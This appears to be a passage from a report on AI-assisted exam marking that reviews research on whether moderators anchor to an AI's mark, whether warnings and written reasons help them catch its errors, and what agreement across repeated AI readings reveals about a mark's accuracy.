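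*Teacher Biases and AI* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Tajali, 2026) describes a planned larger trial with 3,000 teachers, each marking one real handwritten script. A third would work without AI, a third would have an ordinary chatbot, and a third would have an assistant the researchers had set up to give either fair or harsh guidance. The researchers would also vary the name on the script to test whether AI support reduces or increases bias against some students. The trial would show how far harsh guidance moves marks from those unaided teachers give, although having a chatbot to consult is different from being shown a mark. The trial was due to end in July 2026, but in August Monash Business School still listed AI's effect on teachers' biases among the team's future projects, and no results appear to be public.

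### Second markers who could see the first mark

Examination researchers studied the effect of a visible mark long before AI marking. For *Removing the marks from examination scripts before remarking them* (1979), Murphy had two senior examiners re-mark photocopies of 200 scripts, half of which still carried the original examiner's marks and comments. Meadows reports in *The Use of 'Live' Versus Photocopied Scripts in the First Phase Sample* that the marks differed about twice as much when the examiners could not see the originals. The comparison is uncertain because the two halves consisted of different scripts, and one half might have been harder to mark.

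Vidal Rodeiro (2007), in *Agreement between outcomes from different double marking models*, avoided that problem by having examiners re-mark the same 200 scripts in GCSE English and 200 in GCSE Classical Greek with and without the original marks and comments visible. In each subject, two senior or experienced examiners each marked 100 scripts with the marks and comments and the other 100 without them, so that together they covered every script in both conditions.

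| | Original mark hidden | Original mark visible |
|---|---|---|
| Classical Greek (60 marks): average difference from the original | 1.97 | 0.67 |
| Classical Greek: same mark as the original | 17% | 50% |
| English (40 marks): average difference from the original | 5.64 | 1.84 |
| English: same mark as the original | 3% | 36% |

Seeing the original mark and comments reduced the average difference by almost the same proportion in both subjects, about two thirds, even though examiners disagreed far more about English than about Classical Greek.

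The English averages show most clearly how seeing the original marks pulled examiners towards them. When the two examiners could not see those marks, they gave 3.2 marks more than the original examiners on average. When they could, the same two examiners, using the same mark scheme, gave only 0.65 more.

Showing the mark also affects how a board detects errors. In Vidal Rodeiro's study, a script went to the principal examiner if the original mark and the senior examiner's mark differed by more than 10% of the marks available. In English, that happened to 103 of the 200 scripts when the senior examiners worked without the original marks, and to 23 when they could see them. She suggests that needing fewer referrals may be an advantage in large-scale marking, but this is true only if the original marks were right. If they were wrong, the board has just as many errors and fewer referrals to alert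 it to them.

A visible mark did not save time either. Some examiners expected the annotated scripts to be quicker to mark, but they marked five or six scripts an hour either way. However, these examiners had instructions to mark. A moderator whose job is to check might well go faster, though some of the extra speed would come from reading less closely.

#### Whether the visible mark made second marks better

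Closer agreement may mean that the second examiner saw from the comments why the first gave the mark, and rightly agreed. It may also mean that examiners cannot help being influenced. Vidal Rodeiro offers both explanations, but her study cannot separate them because most scripts had no independent reference mark.

*An Investigation of Targeted Double Marking for GCSE and GCE* (Fearnley, 2005) compared examiners' marks with a reference mark from a senior examiner who saw nobody else's marks. Assistant examiners in English and in business studies marked 100 scripts each. Some worked in pairs in which the second examiner could see the first's marks and comments, while others saw no marks or comments from another examiner. Fearnley then tested whether the average of two examiners' marks was closer to the reference than one examiner's mark.

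Averaging two examiners' marks should reduce error, but only as far as their errors are independent. If one examiner is 4 marks too high on a script and the other is 2 too low, their average is only 1 too high. If the second examiner instead follows the first, the average keeps the first examiner's error.

| | Average error of one examiner | Average error of a pair |
|---|---|---|
| English (54 marks), first mark hidden | 3.9 | 3.3 |
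| English, first mark visible | 3.8 | 3.4 |
| Business studies (55 marks), first mark hidden | 5.2 | 4.5 |
| Business studies, first mark visible | 6.3 | 6.3 |

For both conditions, the table uses pairs that Fearnley matched on their previous marking. A second opinion brought a small gain when the examiners worked independently. When the second examiner could see the first mark, the gain was smaller in English and disappeared in business studies. Second examiners who could see the first mark were no closer to the reference in English than those who could not, and they were further from it in business studies, so there is no sign that seeing the mark improved their own judgement. However, different examiners worked in the two conditions, and the business studies group that saw the mark may simply have been less accurate.

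Seniority may not protect against this. Another senior examiner in the English part of the study could see the marks of two assistants, whose averages were 32.4 and 32.5. That examiner averaged 33.6, while the senior examiner who worked independently averaged 35.1 on the same scripts. This is one person in one subject, so it proves little, but exam boards tend to assume that senior examiners are immune.

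Meadows studied senior examiners' routine checks in 2002 of whether assistants were ready to start marking. In most units, the senior examiners disagreed with the assistants more on photocopied scripts than on live ones, where they could see the assistants' marks. But each photocopied script also had a mark fixed in advance, which left the senior examiners less room to agree with the assistants. This comparison is therefore much weaker evidence than those in the experiments.

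#### How far this carries over to AI marks

None of these studies tested showing the mark alone. The second examiners also saw comments, which may explain part of the effect. The results are therefore almost as relevant to showing the mark with reasons, and the mark alone could have a smaller effect.

The first marker was also a trained colleague, and people might treat an AI's mark differently. In the Greek experiment, though, changing the label from colleague to AI altered the remaining error of 3 marks by at most 0.3. If that is typical, the older results are a reasonable guide, because whether a mark is visible matters much more than whose mark it is.

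The older studies probably also look too favourable because their examiners had to produce their own mark for every script. A moderator can finish by doing nothing, which makes it easier to let the first mark stand. The studies also had few examiners, who marked whole scripts rather than single answers. I would not apply the figure of two thirds to an AI moderation screen, but the direction of the effect is hard to doubt.

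### When following the AI's mark helps

Anchoring to a good mark is useful. Suppose that a moderator working alone is typically 3 marks out on an essay, that the AI grader is typically 2 marks out, and that their errors are independent and lean neither way. The moderator sees the AI's mark and moves a fraction w of the way towards it, which is the weight of advice from earlier. The average squared error of the final mark is then

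(1 − w)² × 3² + w² × 2².

When w is two thirds, this comes to 1 + 1.78 = 2.78, so the final mark is typically off by about 1.7 marks. Either the moderator or the AI grader alone would typically be off by more.

But this is an average over many essays. If the AI grader marks one essay 6 marks too high and the moderator, working alone, would have been exactly right, moving two thirds of the way towards the AI's mark leaves the final mark 4 too high. The habit that improves marks overall therefore preserves most of the AI's worst mistakes, which moderators are there to catch. The average gain also shrinks if the AI grader and the moderator tend to make the same mistakes.

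A small study of medical teachers in Brazil shows how much depends on whether the teachers or the AI are better at the task. In *Improving Medical Assessment Validity with Generative AI*, Lopes, Kubrusly and colleagues (2026) asked four professors to classify exam questions using Bloom's taxonomy, which sorts questions by the kind of thinking they require, from remembering a fact to creating something new. A ChatGPT-based tool suggested a category. In an earlier test on 100 other questions, the tool had matched the experts' classification 95% of the time.

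The professors followed the tool in 75.2% of cases. When they overruled it, they were right 29.4% of the time. Taken at face value, these figures mean that most overrides replaced a right answer with a wrong one, and that the professors would have done better by always following the tool.

The 29.4% figure rests on little data, though. The article gives detailed results for two professors. One kept an original answer against the tool's advice 17 times and was right 5 times, which is exactly 29.4%. The other did so 3 times and was right once. The table also includes only cases where the professor's first answer differed from the expert's, so it is unclear how any of those answers could count as right. The questions also seem to have come from the set the researchers used to develop the tool, which may have given it an advantage.

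The study does show a large gap in skill between the professors and the tool. Before seeing the tool's suggestion, the two professors agreed with the expert on 45% and 63% of questions. People that unsure of a task benefit from a suggestion that is nearly always right. Examiners know their mark schemes much better than that, but they can still be less accurate than the AI grader. On the 4-mark maths questions in Singapore, for example, the AI grader matched the reference mark more often than the human markers did. When the AI is more accurate, a moderator who mostly accepts its marks will produce better marks than one who marks alone, but may still miss nearly every error the AI makes.

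### Warning moderators about errors

A board that shows the mark alone can at least tell moderators how often the AI is wrong. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested this in three experiments. Participants decided whether a patient had a made-up disease by judging whether dark or light cells were more common in an image. An AI's answer appeared above each image without reasons, much like a bare mark.

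In the first experiment, 175 university students classified 60 images with the AI's help. The AI was wrong on 10 of them, which were always images with 40% dark cells and 60% light ones. One group learned beforehand that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another that 80% were correct, and a third heard nothing about its accuracy.

| | Catch rate on the AI's wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Told "20% wrong" | 87% |
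| Told "80% correct" | 80% |
| Told nothing | 71% |

The warning did not make people reject good advice. When the AI was right, all three groups overruled it in only about 1% to 2% of cases. A board would want this result, because people caught more errors and overruled hardly any more right answers.

The statistical support is weaker than the table suggests. The only significant difference between groups was between "20% wrong" and no information, and only in the second half of the AI-assisted images. "20% wrong" and "80% correct" did not differ significantly, so the experiment is weak evidence that the first wording works better.

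The difference appeared late because students who had not been warned followed the wrong advice more as the task went on, while the warned students stayed about as cautious as at the start. An experiment with one decision per person, like the one in Greece, could not detect this change. A moderator working through hundreds of scripts has far more time to become less cautious than these students had.

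The uninformed students accepted many of the AI's wrong answers despite having a fair idea of how often it failed. Afterwards they estimated that it had been wrong 22% of the time, which was closer to the true 17% than either of the other groups' estimates. An overall error rate does not show which answers are wrong. If a board's AI grader makes most of its mistakes on one type of question, the board could tell moderators which type to check. The experiments did not test a warning that specific.

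In the second experiment, a general warning that AI can make errors and be biased also made people less likely to pick up the AI's bias. The third experiment added a group that worked without AI, which the Greek study lacked. Even with the warning, people who had the AI's help made more errors than people who worked without AI.

This task was easy enough that people rarely needed help, so the AI could do little except mislead them when it was wrong. The professors in Brazil were in the opposite position. A board can find out which group its own moderators resemble by having them mark a sample of scripts without the AI's marks and comparing their accuracy with the AI grader's for each type of question. Where the moderators are clearly better, showing them the bare mark first is hard to justify.

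## Showing the mark with its reasons

A moderator who sees only a mark has to find any mistake without help. Written reasons can shorten the search by identifying a line of the mark scheme and the part of the answer it applies to, but they can also make a wrong mark seem right.

### Two reasons for one wrong mark

Take the earlier case in which the transcription missed the faint "m" in "80 m", so that the AI grader proposed 3 instead of 4. The moderator's screen could give either of these reasons:

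- "Unit mark not given. The last line reads 80, with no unit."
- "The student chooses a suitable method and applies it well, but the final answer lacks the precision expected for full marks."

A moderator who reads that the last line has no unit can look at that line, see the "m" and raise the mark to 4 within seconds. A moderator who reads "lacks the precision" doesn't know what to check, since the phrase might refer to the unit, the rounding or nothing at all. But the phrase follows two true statements about the student's method and sounds like something an examiner would write, so the moderator may well accept the 3 without opening the mark scheme, which has no mark for precision.

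Even the reason about the unit helps only a moderator who checks it. Students often forget units, so the claim is believable, and a moderator in a hurry may accept it without checking. The screen also has to show the scanned page, because a moderator who sees only the transcript will find no "m" there and wrongly confirm the 3.

Reasons help less when the mark is too high. Suppose another student forgets to square the 8 in the substitution but still writes "80 m". The answer deserves 3, but the AI grader proposes 4 because "method and answer are correct". The grader missed the error, so its reason can't point the moderator to it. A separate line for each marking point would include "substitution correct", which the moderator could at least check against the working.

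### Competition entries screened with and without reasons

The closest randomised comparison of a recommendation alone with the same recommendation plus reasons comes from a competition for health projects, not from marking. *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, reports on 228 people who screened 48 entries to the competition, which was run by MIT Solve, an organisation that supports projects with a social purpose. Seventy-two were experts (the organisation's staff, judges and affiliates) and 156 were students or recent graduates. They either passed an entry to the next round or rejected it.

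GPT-4 had already assessed each entry against five criteria. Three were largely factual, such as whether the project had at least a prototype, and two were matters of judgement, such as whether the entry was good enough to deserve a reviewer's time. Each screener was randomly assigned to two of three conditions: no recommendations, only a pass-or-fail recommendation on each criterion, or the recommendations with a reason of about 200 words for each.

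The table shows how often screeners made the same decision as the AI. The "No AI" column shows how often they did so without seeing its recommendation.

| | No AI | Bare recommendation | Recommendation with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| All entries | 54% | 73% | 75% |
| AI would pass the entry | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| AI would reject it on a factual criterion | 59% | 82% | 79% |
| AI would reject it on a matter of judgement | 24% | 44% | 56% |

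The recommendation alone raised agreement by 19 percentage points, and adding the reasons raised it by only 2 more. The extra agreement came from rejections on matters of judgement, where the reasons added 12 points. On factual criteria, agreement did not differ significantly with or without the reasons. If the same holds for marking, reasons would sway moderators more on a history essay than on the physics calculation, and a wrong mark is also harder to recognise on the essay.

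The AI's recommendations to reject an entry swayed experts and non-experts similarly. Showing the reasons affected the two groups differently only when the AI recommended passing an entry. It then made non-experts more likely to pass the entry but hardly affected experts.

#### Whether the decisions were better

The entries had no answer key, so Lane and colleagues had judges from the organisation rate them separately. If screeners choose well, the entries they pass should have higher ratings than those they reject. The table gives the difference between the two, in points on the judges' scale, calculated from the paper's regression:

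| | No AI | Bare recommendation | Recommendation with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Innovativeness | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Feasibility | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Impact | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.29 |

Screeners separated stronger from weaker entries better with either form of AI help than without it. Lane and colleagues conclude that the recommendation without reasons also worked better than the recommendation with reasons, but their figures support this only weakly. The two displays never differ by more than about 0.07, roughly the size of the standard errors, and the display with reasons did slightly better on feasibility. The uncertainty may be even larger, because the 3,002 decisions cover only 48 entries.

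The findings differ between versions of the study. The 2025 conference version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, reports that AI recommendations, with or without reasons, led to better decisions than screening without AI, and that the reasons brought no further gain. A newer version, quoted at length in Wright's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (2026), concludes that bare recommendations improved decisions but recommendations with reasons did not. According to *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, an article by the technology firm Okoone, decisions in that version were judged against the views of four experts. It therefore remains uncertain whether a recommendation with reasons is better than no AI. In every version, though, the reasons made people follow the AI more but did not clearly improve decisions compared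 with the bare recommendation.

Okoone also reports that, with reasons on the screen, people passed fewer entries that the experts would have rejected, but rejected substantially more that the experts would have passed. A moderation team that behaved like this would become more severe, and a board that looked only at overall accuracy could miss the change.

The prompt may have contributed. Lane and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to pass only entries that clearly met the criterion, and told it that the goal was to flag those that fell short. A model with those instructions will tend to write about faults. An exam board would introduce the same slant if it asked its AI grader to justify every mark it deducts but not the marks it awards.

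#### What the screeners could have checked

Lane and colleagues suggest that screeners who engaged more deeply were more willing to override the AI. They base this on mouse clicks for entries that the AI would have rejected on factual grounds. But in their regression, screeners without AI who clicked more were much more likely to reject such an entry. When screeners saw the AI's reasons, this tendency shrank to about a quarter, but those who clicked more were still more likely to reject the entry, and so to follow the AI. Clicks are also a poor measure of scrutiny here, because screeners who rejected an entry had to take the extra step of selecting the criterion it failed.

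People had little time to check the reasons anyway, because an on-screen timer counted down from two and a half minutes. Five reasons of about 200 words each come to about 1,000 words, which most people need around four minutes to read, not counting the time to read the entry itself. The experiment therefore tested reasons that people could hardly finish reading, let alone verify. The 2025 version found that people followed the AI more when its reasons were persuasive and when they were consistent across the criteria. People with no time to check have little else to go by, but consistency is weak evidence when one model wrote all the reasons.

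Unlike students' scripts, competition entries also have no mark scheme that settles which answers earn credit, and a moderator making a pass-or-fail decision can't move partway towards the AI's mark. About half of the screeners were undergraduates on a business course. An examiner with a detailed mark scheme and a one-line reason is better able to check the AI's mark, so the effect on examiners could be smaller.

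### Written reasons compared with highlighting

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, ran a smaller experiment closer to education. Participants judged whether a tutor's response to a student was effective praise, meaning praise that is specific and credits effort rather than talent. Two senior tutors had labelled the responses in advance, and a learning scientist had settled their disagreements, so each response had a right answer.

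The 95 participants were 47 trained tutors and 48 people from Prolific, a website for recruiting research participants. Everyone used five displays: no AI, GPT-4's yes-or-no label alone, the label with a written reason, the label with relevant phrases highlighted, and the label with both. Each display had 20 responses, and the AI's label was wrong on four of them. Because the label is the same with and without reasons, this design isolates the effect of the reasons.

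Chen and colleagues report how often participants were wrong when the AI was wrong and when it was right. For the trained tutors, these convert into the measures used earlier for moderators:

| | Catch rate | False overturn rate | Likelihood ratio | Correct decisions | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label alone | 34% | 21% | 1.7 | 70% | 5.9 |
| Label and written reason | 25% | 16% | 1.6 | 73% | 10.3 |
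| Label and highlighting | 35% | 20% | 1.7 | 71% | 11.1 |
| Label and both | 28% | 16% | 1.8 | 73% | 11.9 |

When tutors saw written reasons, they let more of the AI's errors stand and overturned fewer of its correct labels. Across all participants, both effects were statistically significant, but the difference in accuracy was not, and the likelihood ratio barely changed. The reasons therefore made tutors more willing to accept whatever label the AI gave, but no better at telling right labels from wrong ones.

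Accuracy rose slightly in the table only because the AI was right more often than the tutors. Among 100 responses with 20 AI errors, showing the reasons would lead tutors to miss about 2 more errors and wrongly change about 4 fewer correct labels. At the same rates, it would reduce accuracy if the AI were wrong on more than about 36% of responses. If the only benefit is that tutors defer more to the AI, removing them would increase deference further, and the AI alone was right 80% of the time. With an error rate of 20%, review has to reach a likelihood ratio of 4 to improve on the AI, and no display came close to that.

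Tutors working without AI were right on 48% of the responses that the AI got wrong and 75% of the others, so the AI tended to fail where people struggled too. On the responses it got wrong, seeing the AI's label lowered the tutors' accuracy from 48% to 34%, and adding a written reason lowered it further to 25%. The reasons therefore did the most harm on the responses where an independent check of the AI was most needed.

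The Prolific participants followed the AI more than the tutors did. That made them more accurate overall, because the AI was usually right, but they caught fewer of its errors (25% with the label alone and 20% with a written reason).

Highlighting had no significant effect on either kind of error. It directs people to the relevant text, but the tutors needed less than seven seconds to judge a response without AI, so they had little to search. The highlights also marked only phrases that the model identified as meeting the standard, so they could not show that something was missing. Highlighting could help more in a four-page essay, where finding the relevant sentence takes longer.

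The experiment encouraged participants to rely on the AI, because its first five suggestions were always correct to keep them from losing confidence in it. It also tested only one quick kind of judgement, and Chen and colleagues caution that essay grading may pose different problems.

#### A right mark with a wrong reason

A reason can also be wrong when the mark is right. Suppose the physics student did leave out the unit, and the AI grader correctly proposes 3 but explains that the student "did not state the equation". The moderator can see the equation on the first line, so may conclude that the AI grader took the mark off unfairly and raise the 3 to a 4. The faulty reason would then have caused a false overturn.

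People may instead try to reconcile a flawed explanation with the AI's decision. Chen and colleagues describe earlier work by Morrison and colleagues on decisions about images, in which most people who saw a flawed explanation for a correct decision did this rather than immediately doubt the decision. This habit keeps moderators from rejecting correct marks because of bad reasons, but it also leads them to explain away oddities that could reveal a wrong mark. In the same work, people questioned the AI more when a visual explanation and a written one contradicted each other. An interface could therefore show the passage behind each reason, so that moderators can easily notice a mismatch.

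### Experiments that change more than the reasons

*AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (Lu, Ju and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger trial, in which teaching assistants worked with detailed AI suggestions on real student essays. The researchers built a system called FeedbackWriter for an introductory economics course with 354 students and 11 assistants. For each line of the rubric, the system highlights the sentences that seem relevant, suggests whether the essay meets the requirement and drafts a comment. The assistant can move the highlight, reverse the judgement, or edit or discard the comment. The system leaves the score and the final comment blank, so the assistant has to fill them in before anything reaches the student.

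On the first assignment, half of the students received comments from assistants who had this help, and half from assistants who had only the rubric and a bank of past comments. The groups swapped for the second assignment. Students who received AI-assisted comments wrote better revisions, by about half a standard deviation, which would move an average student to around the 70th percentile. The two conditions did not differ on a later test of what students had learned.

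This result does not show whether reasons help moderators. The trial compared the whole package with no AI, so it cannot separate the effect of the highlights and comments from that of the proposed judgements. It also measured how well students revised, not whether assistants scored essays correctly. The assistants said that the suggestions helped them notice errors they had overlooked and that the AI's mistakes were easy to correct. These reports are encouraging, but the comparison of trust ratings and overturns in Singapore shows why a board should not treat them as a measure of the share of AI errors that moderators catch.

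The preparatory work for FeedbackWriter is more useful for designing a moderation screen. Lu and colleagues followed five experienced assistants through 20 sessions and found that they worked through the rubric one line at a time, skimming the essay for relevant sentences, deciding whether those sentences were adequate, and then writing a comment. The search was especially slow and tiring. When a reason quotes the relevant sentence, the assistant can skip the search and decide whether the sentence is adequate. When it gives only a verdict, that decision is already made, but the assistant still has to search the essay for the evidence.

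The trial planned by Goulas and colleagues, *How Context Shapes Teachers' Use of AI Grading*, would come closest to answering the question for teachers. But teachers who see the one-sentence reason would also see extra context about the task and the rubric, so if they caught more wrong grades, that context could be the cause. A fourth group that saw the grade and the extra context, but no reason, would settle this.

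The trial would also measure how heavy teachers find the workload and how much grades differ between teachers. Similar grades would not necessarily be accurate, since teachers might all follow the same wrong suggestion. The trial was due to finish in January 2026, but no results appear to be public.

### When explanations reduce over-reliance

Before language models came into wide use, researchers were arguing about whether explanations help people catch AI errors. In *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (2021), Bansal and colleagues had people classify the sentiment of reviews and answer logic questions with an AI's help. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong, and did not improve the combined accuracy of the person and the AI.

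Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, replied that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit. They tested this with mazes for which an AI suggested the exit. Solving a large maze is tedious, but following a drawn path is quick, and a path that crosses a wall is plainly wrong. When the explanation made checking much easier than doing the task, people relied less on the AI's wrong answers.

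Fok and Weld go further in *In Search of Verifiability*, arguing that an explanation helps a person outperform the AI only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer, and that most explanations do not. An explanation of how a model weighed its evidence, for example, does not show the reader whether the conclusion is true.

Their argument applies well to marking, because some reasons take much longer to check than others. Suppose that marking an essay properly takes ten minutes. If the reason is "the student relies on a single source, in paragraph 2", a moderator can go straight to paragraph 2, but must skim the rest to confirm that there is no other source. If the reason is "the argument is somewhat underdeveloped", the moderator has to read the essay and form a view to check it, which takes the full ten minutes. The moderator must then either spend that time or accept a reason that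 sounds plausible without checking it.

The newer experiments fit this account but do not prove it. The written reasons that Chen and colleagues tested added four or five seconds to a decision that took about six, so they did not reduce the effort of checking. The screeners in the competition did not have time to read all the text they were given. Neither experiment gave people a reason as easy to check as the path through the maze. In marking itself, the best sign that the form of a reason matters is that teachers in Singapore were better at telling right marks from wrong ones with step-by-step reasons than with summaries.

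Work from 2026 has mostly strengthened the case against persuasive prose. In a study summarised in PulseAugur's *LLM narrative explanations don't boost human decision accuracy*, Marusich and colleagues tested explanations written by language models in classification tasks. People relied on the AI more with the explanations than with its predictions alone, but were not significantly more accurate. According to ScienceToStartup's summary, they also relied on it more when its predictions were wrong. More persuasive explanations may also have slowed people down and made it harder for them to tell which predictions were right.

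There is also evidence that explanations can help. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) had people act as lenders who could consult an AI's predictions of which borrowers would default. In one experiment, explanations improved decisions when they complemented information that only the participant had, yet participants undervalued them. An examiner marking an unusual answer may also have information that the AI lacks. If the AI grader's reason is "method not in the mark scheme", an examiner who knows the method is valid can overturn the mark.

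Chan also found that people avoided explanations when their bonuses depended on borrowers repaying, although they still wanted the predictions. The explanations could reveal that the AI penalised women or non-White borrowers, and participants seemed to prefer not to know. Moderators have less reason to avoid explanations, but those paid per script still have a motive to skip them. A board that puts reasons behind a button should record how often moderators open them before counting the reasons as a safeguard.

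Researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory reviewed 18,254 papers on explainable AI from a decade and found that only 126 backed their claims with tests on people, according to Bug's *Samo 0,7 % objašnjive AI testirano na ljudima*. So when a supplier describes its AI grader as explainable, a board can reasonably ask whether anyone has watched moderators use the explanations when the marks were wrong.

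### Whether the stated reasons are the real reasons

A reason can be true of the student's work without having influenced the mark. It can also be false and still describe what happened, as when the AI grader took a mark off because the transcript left out the "m" the student had written. When a moderator is checking a single script, it matters more that the reason is true. The real cause matters when a board wants to predict the AI grader's other mistakes, rule out bias or defend a mark on appeal.

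Lane and colleagues describe the reasons in their experiment as plausible text, not a record of how the model made its decision. GPT-4 wrote out its reasoning, then a short explanation, and then a percentage for how likely the entry was to meet the criterion. The reasons could therefore influence the percentage, but they may have left out other things that influenced it.

GPT-4 wrote its reasons before the researchers applied the cut-off that turned its percentages into recommendations, so the reasons could not mention the cut-off. The researchers set it at 75%, a figure they call somewhat arbitrary and chose so that the AI would reject more than half of the entries. Because of the cut-off, an entry with a score of 70% received a "fail", although GPT-4 had judged it more likely than not to meet the criterion. Marking systems can have the same gap wherever software rounds, averages or scales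 a model's marks after the model has explained them.

A board can test whether the stated reasons match the AI grader's behaviour by changing the student's answer. If the stated reason for a 3 is a missing unit, adding the unit should raise the mark to 4. If the mark stays at 3, something else was keeping it there. The board should also check whether the mark changes after edits that should not affect it, such as correcting the spelling in a science answer. Each version needs several readings, because the grader can give different marks to identical answers.

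If the model writes its reasons before the mark, a board can also edit the reasons. For example, it can replace "unit missing" with "unit present" and let the model continue to the mark. If the model still gives 3, that statement had little effect on the mark. Passing both tests would show that the stated reason has some influence on the mark, but not that it is the only influence.

Bias is the hardest thing to find by reading reasons. The explanations in Chan's experiment could expose discrimination because they showed which characteristics affected the prediction. If a language model marks down a regional dialect, however, its reasons are unlikely to mention the dialect. They may instead include "expression is sometimes unclear", the sort of rationalisation that Naismith and colleagues warned about. A moderator could find an awkward sentence in almost any script to support that comment.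 To detect the bias, a board has to compare marks for matched answers that differ only in dialect.

For the same reason, a moderator should not simply pass the AI grader's text to a student who appeals. A moderator who has checked the answer against the mark scheme can give their own reasons for a decision that a person actually made.

### What makes a reason checkable

The difference lies mostly in the wording, as these invented examples show:

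| Hard to check | Easier to check |
|---|---|
| The final answer lacks precision. | Unit mark not given: the last line reads "80", with no unit. |
| The student makes limited use of evidence. | One source used, in paragraph 2. This band requires two. |
| The effect of the tax is only partly explained. | Effect on producers not found. Closest passages: sentences 4 and 11. |
| The method and answer are correct. | Equation: line 1. Substitution: line 2. Value and unit: line 3. |

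Each reason on the right identifies a requirement and where to look. It helps if the reasons also cover the whole mark, with one entry per marking point and a total that matches the proposed mark. A moderator can then see at once if the AI grader has listed three earned marks and proposed a 4. Marks given need reasons as well as marks withheld, because otherwise the screen draws attention only to marking that is too harsh, and overly generous marking goes unchecked.

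The AI grader should be required to quote the transcript in its reasons, because software can check that the quoted words appear there. If they do not, the system can reject the reason before a moderator sees it. This check will not catch errors in the transcript itself, so clicking a quotation should open the matching part of the scanned page.

Claims that something is missing are still hard to check. A moderator can confirm that an essay mentions producers by finding one sentence, but has to read the whole essay to confirm that it doesn't. Listing the closest passages is a compromise, and FeedbackWriter's highlights do something similar. The list helps if the AI grader found the right passage but misjudged it. If the grader missed the passage, the list will lead the moderator to the wrong sentences and may give them false confidence that they have checked the claim.

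The length and tone of the reasons also matter. The competition screeners had 200 words per criterion, while a reason such as "unit mark not given" takes four. Praise, general remarks about quality and phrases such as "clearly" or "a careful reading shows" add nothing a moderator can verify, so a designer can instruct the model to leave them out and have software flag any it still includes.

Many essay marks depend on an overall judgement that no single line can justify. For such judgements, Lane and colleagues suggest that an AI should offer tentative observations and several points of view rather than one confident case. If the proposed mark for an essay is 14 out of 20, the screen could show the best evidence for a higher mark and for a lower one, each with a quotation. The moderator would then have to weigh the two, which is closer to marking than approving a paragraph in favour of 14.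 This would take longer, and a model can write a persuasive case for a bad mark in either direction, so a board would need to test this display on wrong marks, as it would any other display.

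## What agreement across repeated readings says about a mark

A count such as "17 of 20" gives a moderator nothing to check on the student's page. It is useful only if marks with high counts are right more often than marks with low ones, and by enough to matter.

### How to calculate agreement

The AI grader reads the same answer k times, and software summarises the k marks. Suppose that 20 readings of the physics answer give 3 marks seventeen times, 4 marks twice and 2 marks once. Several summaries are possible:

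| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Majority share | readings with the most common mark ÷ k | 17/20 = 0.85 |
| Lead over the runner-up | (17 − 2)/20 | 0.75 |
| Number of different marks | 2, 3 and 4 | 3 |
| Entropy | sum of −p × ln p, where p is each mark's share | 0.52 |
| Standard deviation | typical distance from the average mark, 3.05 | 0.38 |

Entropy is zero when all the readings agree and grows as the marks scatter. The first four measures come from the benchmark *How Uncertain Is the Grade?* (Li, Filippov and colleagues, 2026), which treats marks as ordered labels and ignores the distance between them. That suits a scale from 0 to 3. But if an essay marked out of 20 gets ten readings of 12 and ten of 13, the majority share is 50%, and it is still 50% if the ten 13s are replaced by 18s. The standard deviation rises from 0.5 to 3, so the spread is the better summary for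 long scales.

The number of readings matters too. A model that gives a certain mark 85% of the time has a 44% chance of giving it in all five of five readings, but only a 4% chance of giving it in all twenty of twenty. Even a model that gives the mark 55% of the time will reach "5 of 5" about once in twenty attempts.

### What changes from one reading to the next

In the simplest set-up, only the random choice of tokens changes between readings. The prompt, mark scheme and model stay the same, and usually the transcript does too. If the software transcribed the physics answer once and lost the "m" from "80 m", the model marks an answer without a unit in every reading. The screen may then show "3/4, 20 of 20" for an answer that deserves 4.

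A designer can vary more than this, for example by transcribing the page again, rewording the prompt, reordering the mark scheme or using another model. Agreement will usually fall, but any that remains is better evidence, because the mark stayed the same despite changes that should not affect it.

A model's repeated answers can agree partly because the options are always in the same order. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) shuffled the options in 48 multiple-choice science questions and asked two models again. GPT-4.1's most common answer kept the same content across the different orders on only 56% of questions, and the smaller GPT-4.1-mini's on 35%. These were not marking tasks, but a mark scheme also lists its levels in some order, and a board could test whether reversing that order changes the marks.

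Changing the model can shift a mark far more than repeating the reading with the same model. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), Sunkavalli had 12 models mark 977 Portuguese essays on a 1,000-point scale. On average, the harshest model marked the same essays 219 points lower than the most lenient. Replacing a model with another version or generation from the same provider shifted marks by up to 133 points. Agreement across one model's repeated readings would not reveal these differences.

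Different models agree much more closely on some tasks. Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, used two models, each at three levels of reasoning effort, to mark responses to 24 questions from Taiwanese national exams. The choice among these six graders accounted for only 0.2% of the variation in marks. Most of the questions had an official answer, and the same two models had written the responses, so this was probably an easier test than marking essays by real students.

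Agreement between models from different companies is not independent confirmation, because the models can share a mistake. Ding compared GPT-4.1 with each of three Claude models on questions that both models got wrong. They chose the same wrong option on 10 of 15 questions (67%), 10 of 14 (71%) and 6 of 12 (50%). Chance would have produced about 31%, 38% and 27%, given each model's general preference for certain letters. All three samples are small, and the last result was not statistically significant.

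### Shared error and random error

Each reading can be written as

reading = reference mark + shared error + random error.

The shared error is the same in every reading of that script, while the random error changes each time and averages out to zero. If the random errors are independent and have variance σ², the average of k readings has an expected squared error of

(shared error)² + σ²/k.

More readings shrink the second term and leave the first untouched.

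Suppose an essay's reference mark is 15, and 19 of 20 readings give 12 while the other gives 13. The average is 12.05 and the most common mark is 12, so both are about 3 marks too low. The readings have a standard deviation of only 0.22, so another 20 would probably give an average within about 0.1 of this one. A thousand more readings would estimate the same wrong mark more precisely.

Suppose a second essay also deserves 15. Its 20 readings range from 13 to 17 and average 15, but only 6 give exactly 15. A moderator would see "12, given by 19 of 20 readings" for the first essay and "15, given by 6 of 20" for the second, so the wrong mark would show much higher agreement than the right one.

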